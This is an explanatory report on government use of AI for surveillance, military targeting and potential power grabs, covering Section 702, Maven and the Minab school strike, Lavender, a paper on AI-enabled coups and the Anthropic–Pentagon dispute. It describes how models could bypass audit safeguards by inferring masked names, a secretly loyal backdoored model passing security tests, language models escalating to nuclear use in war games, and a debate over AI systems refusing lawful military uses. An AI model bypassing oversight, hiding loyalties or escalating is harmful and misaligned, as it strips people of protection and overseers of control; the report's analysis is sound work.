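The other large source is foreign-intelligence collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence (ODNI), estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. When Americans write to a target, agencies collect those messages too, and the government has refused to estimate how many Americans this affects. The FBI can then search the collection for an American by name without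 a warrant. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to rule that such searches generally need one. The government's surveillance powers now partly depend on the appeal, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because court orders issued before that date remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, they would generally need an individual order for each target. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies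 and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, while Wyden and others insist on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

According to official figures, the FBI cut its searches about Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 total was a third higher than the year before. These counts may be incomplete. The Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, cites press reports of a secret court opinion from March 2026. The opinion reportedly found that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had used filtering tools to find Americans' communications without following the rules for searches. Outsiders cannot check this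 until the government publishes the opinion.

### Why "lawful" can include mass analysis

The dispute over filtering tools shows a wider weakness. The rules mostly govern how an agency gets data and when an analyst may look up a particular American, and they do much less to regulate software that reads all the data.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), by the same Brennan Center author as the journal's article on commercial data, argues that models could get around safeguards for Americans. One safeguard applies when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, which leaves a record for auditors. A model can answer "who is organising this protest?" without anyone typing a name. Another safeguard replaces Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants a name must request it. A model may be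 able to work out the name from the rest of the report, leaving no request to review. Almost nothing is public about whether agencies have used models this way.

The rules are even looser under Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect communications overseas in bulk, without a specific target or a court's approval. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

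The Pentagon's technology chief has said that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon does not count buying their data in bulk as surveillance. The government takes the same view of foreign-intelligence programmes that pick up Americans' messages. So an agency could buy records on millions of people, link them and have a model write a summary of each person, and still truthfully say that it obeys the law. That is why Anthropic refused a contract for "any lawful use". Wyden asked several other AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse bulk data on Americans, and none denied it.

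### What governments are known to do

In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an inquiry into intelligence agencies with the United Kingdom as its main example. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to sift public and private data, and can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The inquiry had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It makes a good case that agencies have the tools and want to use them, but it cannot show how many people they profile or how often they are wrong about someone.

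Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read licence plates to police, businesses and homeowners' associations. Each camera records the cars that pass it, and a shared network of cameras can show where a car went all week. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that the cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits on the data. Officers must enter a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to learn anything from. Concern about Flock crosses party lines. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warn in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that the company has built a system that can track dissenters.

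Immigration enforcement comes closest to the full sequence, from collecting data to imposing a penalty. As well as ICE's Palantir tool, Privacy International points to "Catch and Revoke", a reported 2025 programme that used AI to review the social-media accounts of student visa holders. If the reports are right, the state used software to choose whom to examine, and went from reading posts to threatening deportation.

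Flock is one of six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, in countries from the United States to China. They traced each from conception to daily use and looked for features that help governments repress people. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, especially the pooling of data that people had given for another purpose. For example, Moscow's metro introduced face payment as a convenience for passengers, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests.

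The study cannot show that the danger is equal everywhere, because it uses six selected cases and leaves the features that restrain misuse for later work. Its own evidence suggests that those features matter. Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud system after audits found bias, and it was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. The study also complicates the argument about language models, because a state willing to detain innocent people can do without a sophisticated model. In Xinjiang, in western China, police pool medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority but use simple rules to decide whom to detain.

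The best evidence that surveillance technology suppresses protest also comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched news reports of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition, and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. To test whether the purchases reduced later unrest, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that usually brings protesters out produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Companies that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the state, so spending on political control helped to finance innovation.

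The weather method makes it less likely that the fall in protest was a coincidence, though places that bought more cameras may have differed in other ways. The study shows that this kind of technology can keep people from protesting, but it covers facial recognition rather than linked files, in a country where courts do little to restrain the police. It does not measure how much a democracy's courts and press would weaken the effect.

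### The agencies' case

Intelligence agencies say that they need these powers to find threats. Section 702 contributes to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee. Even Wyden calls Section 702 "undeniably a useful tool". The figure does not show how often the information was decisive, but a source used so heavily is unlikely to be worthless.

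Section 702's record is evidence for a method that starts with a chosen foreign target and works outwards. Ranking a whole population is much harder because so few people in it are planning an attack, just as a street camera struggles when few people in the crowd are wanted. Suppose that 3,300 people in the United States are planning an attack, and that a model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 of the planners along with about 330,000 other people. Agencies would also struggle to measure the error rate, since nobody can tell whether a flagged person who never attacks was harmless or abandoned a plan.

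The same arithmetic makes political profiling easier, because many people share the same opinion. Suppose 100 million people oppose the government, and a much worse model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in ten of everyone else. About four in five people it flags would be real opponents. Mass analysis is therefore likely to work better for listing a government's critics than for catching terrorists.

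Agencies can also argue that a machine is less intrusive than a person. If software discards 495 of a suspect's 500 messages and an analyst reads the other five, the suspect has kept some privacy. After interviews and focus groups with 14 officials and lawyers, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald suggested in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023) that some automated systems might intrude more at first but less in the long run. They added that someone would have to develop a way to measure the reduction, and urged agencies to track the cumulative intrusion when several systems feed into one another.

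The argument holds for people whose messages an analyst would have read anyway, but not for the far larger number whom agencies previously lacked the resources to read about. British law shows how easily this larger group can be overlooked. Lord Anderson's *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) considered a Home Office proposal for lighter rules on bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament adopted a version of it in 2024. A property register and a hospital's staff list would both seem to qualify, and in the earlier example those two records linked the phone to a name.

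## How AI selects military targets

Armies, like intelligence agencies, record far more than their staff can review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to have software review this material first. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, now also helps officers choose targets, match them with weapons and order strikes. Palantir, which also makes ICE's data tool, is the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, the system has roughly 80,000 users.

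### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher. The video goes into Maven along with satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals. (In 2024, Central Command, or Centcom, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven 179 data sources.) A computer-vision model picks out the truck and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the truck looks like a valid target, someone nominates it, and officers rank it against other nominations by the commander's priorities.

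Maven then compares the aircraft and other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends one. An officer approves the strike. In the Army's version, the software then sends the target and the order to fire straight to an artillery unit, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Afterwards, analysts use new footage to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

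Targeting a naval base is slower because the base does not move. Planners keep it in a database of known sites, sometimes for years, and normally take 72 hours to plan an air strike on it. The main danger is that its database entry is out of date, whereas with the truck it is that software or an analyst misreads the image. A better vision model does not help with an outdated entry unless someone runs it on a new image.

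Even a correct detection may give an officer very little information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but it could not identify the people inside. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

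In an early test, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, Maven's rate was only 30%. The test is old, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures. Ukraine's own system identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time, according to *What is the kill chain*, published by the country's Ministry of Defence. How often such a system mistakes a harmless vehicle for a military one matters more for civilians.

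### Where language models come in

Palantir has connected language models to Maven so that officers can question it in ordinary English. The models can summarise reports, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

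The first such model was Anthropic's Claude. The government ordered agencies to phase it out after a dispute over Anthropic's usage policy. In June 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn declaration that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. Those workflows helped the military fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Accounts differ on how close these models come to choosing targets. The Decoder, a technology site, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest". Both reports could describe the same process, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer nominates it.

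Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. Some air-defence systems from the 1980s, such as Patriot and Aegis, can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on. The value of human approval depends on what the approving officer knows and how long they have to decide. An officer who sees only a dot on a map and a recommendation, and has a minute to decide, adds little to the software's choice.

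### How much time each target gets

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The American total had passed 13,000 by 6 April, the eve of a ceasefire, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Israel reported about 4,000 targets, according to The Jerusalem Post, which brings the combined total to about 17,000 in just under 40 days. The two countries claimed about 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months against Islamic State, according to Airwars figures in WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*.

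These totals are rough because "target" has no fixed meaning. Israel made 10,800 attacks on its 4,000 targets, which had 6,700 separate components. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites officials who counted over 15,000 targets hit by the United States and Israel by day 14, and estimates that Israel hit more than half of them. That would be over 7,500, yet Israel's total for the whole war is 4,000, so some of the counts probably refer to individual attacks.

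A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The attention each one gets depends on how many people share the work and when they do it:

| Assumed staff for 1,000 targets | Working time per target |
|---|---|
| One officer approving every target around the clock | 86 seconds |
| 20 people working 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
| 200 people working 12 hours each | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 people working 12 hours each | 24 hours |
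| 100 people working 12 hours a day for the two weeks before | 17 hours |

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source for the figures of 20 and 2,000. It reports that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team of about 20 people matched an Iraq-war team of about 2,000. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. The last row of the table matters because planners had prepared many of those targets in advance, so a target came up every 86 seconds, but that is not necessarily how long anyone spent on it. Army leaders want to go much faster. Their goal is 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give a team of 20 the equivalent of 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

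Faster targeting also leads to more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that hits 100 targets a day makes a wrong strike every ten days on average, and a force that hits 1,000 makes one every day.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at about 10:45 local time, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between the two from 2013 to 2016. The school also had its own website.

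After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and asked their parents by phone to collect them. Just Security reports that the second strike hit that room and describes three impacts on the compound. A later Bloomberg investigation found that two missiles hit the school and its grounds.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, fragments match that weapon, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate it. An official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment also found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump first blamed Iran but later said he would accept the investigation's results.

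The death toll remains uncertain. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg reported more than 150, at least 123 of them children. NPR reported at least 165 in March, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. Livingstone gives a total of at least 168, so part of the disagreement may come from confusing the number of children killed with the total.

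Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Centcom reportedly took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the base. An analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Officers are supposed to check old data against newer images, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

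The military also had fewer people to catch the mistake. Hegseth had cut about 90% of the Pentagon staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that Centcom refilled "a handful" of those posts for the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg, nobody from that staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The role of AI is the least certain part. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Its headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has published no conclusion. Bloomberg's sources said staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes, and that some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Sources in Semafor's *Humans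 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did include warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven. If officers ignored a warning, the military needs to enforce its own rules, but if they relied on Maven to warn them and it didn't, the military also needs to change the software or what it tells people to expect from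 it.

On the present evidence, the school was on the target list because a file was out of date, and haste and staff cuts made it less likely that anyone would notice. Armies made this kind of mistake before AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military agency. Misplaced trust in Maven may have contributed to the mistake at Minab, but the public evidence does not prove it.

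The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. Centcom's commander said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. Officials told Bloomberg that by September the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

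### Do people check what the software tells them?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested whether people defer to a machine's advice on whether to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The participants were untrained and the task was deliberately hard, so the size of the effect may differ for targeting officers.

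Training seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A military that gives Maven to tens of thousands of new users will have many people who know only a little about AI. Experienced crews make such mistakes too. In 2003 an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified it as an incoming missile.

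The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, the army had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, yet officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a target entered the family home.

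If those figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The Israeli military disputes the account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts examine each target independently.

The officers also said that commanders allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. That policy was a human decision, but it would have had far less effect if analysts had needed days to find each name.

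### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models make decisions in a simulated crisis. Each model played all eight countries for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate unpredictably, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

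Neither study had people play the same games, so they cannot show that models are more warlike than generals. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts on strategy but differed on particular actions, and were sometimes more aggressive.

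All these models are now out of date, and a model may act differently when it recognises that it is in a game. The results have little bearing on whether software can tell a school from a barracks. They matter more for Maven's newer role of suggesting courses of action, where a model that consistently leans towards escalation could influence a commander who has no time to think of alternatives.

### Can AI make strikes more precise?

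Supporters argue that AI can save civilians by checking more sources than a person has time for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The tool always checks the military's global No Strike List, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir's engineers want to add phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict also thinks AI could help, but sees a tension between speed and careful checking.

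The supporters can point to Minab, where the school had a public website and a 2018 satellite image showed its playground markings. Software could have compared old and new images of every site on the list, which the remaining staff evidently did not do. The military seems to have used AI to speed up the wrong step.

There is little evidence, however, that AI has reduced civilian deaths. The comparison between teams of 20 and 2,000 measured efficiency, not harm to civilians. Precise weapons don't necessarily prevent them either, because a missile can land exactly where planners aimed it and still hit a school. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017. That doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year and the military keeps secret which strikes used the software.

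The Pentagon could test the claim by taking an old target list, planting known errors in it, such as a clinic recorded as a weapons depot, and giving it to teams with and without Maven, some working at the pace of the Iran war. It could then count how many errors each team caught and how many valid targets it wrongly rejected. For real strikes, the Pentagon could record which software officers used and publish both civilian deaths per strike and total civilian deaths. Both figures are needed because if AI halved the deaths per strike but led to ten times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die.

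## Who can refuse when the state uses AI

Governments have always needed many people's help to do something illegal or cruel. Soldiers, police officers, clerks and analysts provide that help, but sometimes they refuse, stall or call a journalist. The US Army targeting team that matched an earlier team of about 2,000 had only about 20 people, so about 1,980 fewer people could have objected to an order.

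On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within hours 190 legislators had got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later attributed this partly to the soldiers' half-hearted performance. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed. Software in the soldiers' place would have carried out the orders unless its makers had built it to refuse.

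### How many people have to agree

Suppose each person in an operation independently has a 1% chance of blocking or exposing it. With n people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A leader who needs only a few people can also pick them for loyalty, which might cut each person's chance to 0.1%.

| People needed | Chance that someone blocks or exposes it, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
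| 2,000 | almost 100% | 86% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A leader who cuts the staff from 2,000 to 20 and chooses the 20 carefully reduces the chance that someone refuses from near certainty to 2%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but members of a unit copy one another, and a lone objector usually can't stop anything. Even so, needing fewer people helps the leader under almost any assumptions.

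### The argument about coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought follow this reasoning to its conclusion in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, above all in the armed forces and the civil service.
2. Enough of those people may refuse that many attempts fail and many would-be usurpers never try.
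3. AI that is more capable than people will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials.
4. A few people could control what that AI does.

If all four premises are true, a very small group could carry out a coup, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways the fourth could come true. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to the leader rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which then passes its security tests and is deployed in military robots. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for cyberattacks, weapons design and strategy.

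History supports the first premise well. The third is a forecast, and much more of it would have to come true for a coup than for repression. In a coup, somebody has to occupy the parliament and the television station, and no army yet has robots that could do that. For repression, a government can use a model instead of analysts to list its critics, although it still needs officers to make the arrests. Those officers know less than the analysts did. An officer given a name from a ranked list may not know that the person's only offence was to organise a march, and so may have no reason to refuse.

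One objection is that people hardly ever refuse, so replacing them with AI would remove a safeguard that barely existed. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered his men the chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów, in Poland. About a dozen of some 500 accepted at first, according to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992).

Leaders can also replace people who refuse orders, even without AI. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army jailed him and sent the troops in under other officers.

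Both objections are strong where a regime has years to fill its ranks with loyal people. They are weaker in a crisis that lasts hours or days, as Yoon's lasted one night, because a plotter can't replace half the officer corps without alarming the rest. Every new recruit is also another person who might refuse, unlike another copy of a program. So AI threatens a check that is usually weak but has mattered a great deal in short crises, especially in countries whose courts and parliaments still worked.

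### Models that refuse illegal orders

If software replaces people who could refuse illegal orders, its makers could train it to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, should obey the core of constitutional and criminal law when they work in high-stakes settings such as government, and should refuse illegal instructions even from the people they serve. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot profit from a crime by delegating it to an employee.

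A model that refused reliably might be a better check than a soldier, because every copy would refuse and it has no family to threaten. But if the training fails, or someone with access to the model removes the refusals, every copy will obey.

The hardest question is whose reading of the law the model should follow. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that the CIA could waterboard prisoners without breaking the law against torture. A model that deferred to government lawyers would have accepted that advice. If the model relied on its own reading instead, the company that trained it would in effect decide what the law means, with no appeal. One compromise is a model that refuses flagrantly illegal orders, such as one to defy a court ruling, and refers doubtful ones to a judge or an independent inspector. Referral takes time, which a commander may not have. The model would also struggle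 to check the facts it is given, so it might obey an order that falsely described journalists as gunmen.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two further difficulties. Many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. And legislators wrote the law for people, so it may permit actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of a machine. Reading a stranger's public posts, for example, is legal and usually harmless, but an agency that has a model read everyone's posts can cause harm.

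Law-following AI would protect people from a leader who breaks the law, but would do little about one who exploits loopholes or has the votes to change the law. This gap is serious because the government already regards mass analysis of purchased data as legal, and a model that followed that interpretation would do the analysis.

Some developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic told TIME magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. Military models may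 therefore not have this rule, and the public does not know what they would refuse.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over a contract, so the constitution played no part in it. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its usage policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

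That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

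At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Michael had called the company a hostile party in a memorandum two days earlier, but that morning he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close".

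OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff.

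These terms are close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, although the word "intentional" leaves room for data that agencies collect on Americans by accident. They are much weaker on weapons, because OpenAI's clause adds little to what Pentagon policy already forbids. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a senior review, but does not ban autonomous weapons. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, called its safety arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

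### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first. The procurement law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

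The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first said that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version before delivery. Lin saw no basis for suspecting this and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

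The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that using Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority saw weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job.

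The ruling concerned a separate law, so it did not overturn the California judgment. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, but under Lin's judgment the wider bans were illegal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). An analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it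 had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

Lin's account of the motive is hard to dispute. Officials told Anthropic that they were close to a deal, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed it would sabotage their weapons. The underlying worry about sabotage is more reasonable, because no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the worry is a reason to test them all more thoroughly.

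### Who should decide

The government holds that elected officials, and the people who answer to them, should decide how the armed forces use their tools within the law. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A military that depends on a few AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden missions, would in effect share command with them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government in the appeal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

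This fear has a precedent. Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network, said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Anyone who thinks Musk should not have that power has reason to worry about giving it to Amodei, even if they agree with Amodei about surveillance. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the proposal would have involved a company executive in decisions during a military operation. According to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, the government also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed limits into its products to reflect its own morality. If it had, soldiers could find out in combat that their software would not do what they needed.

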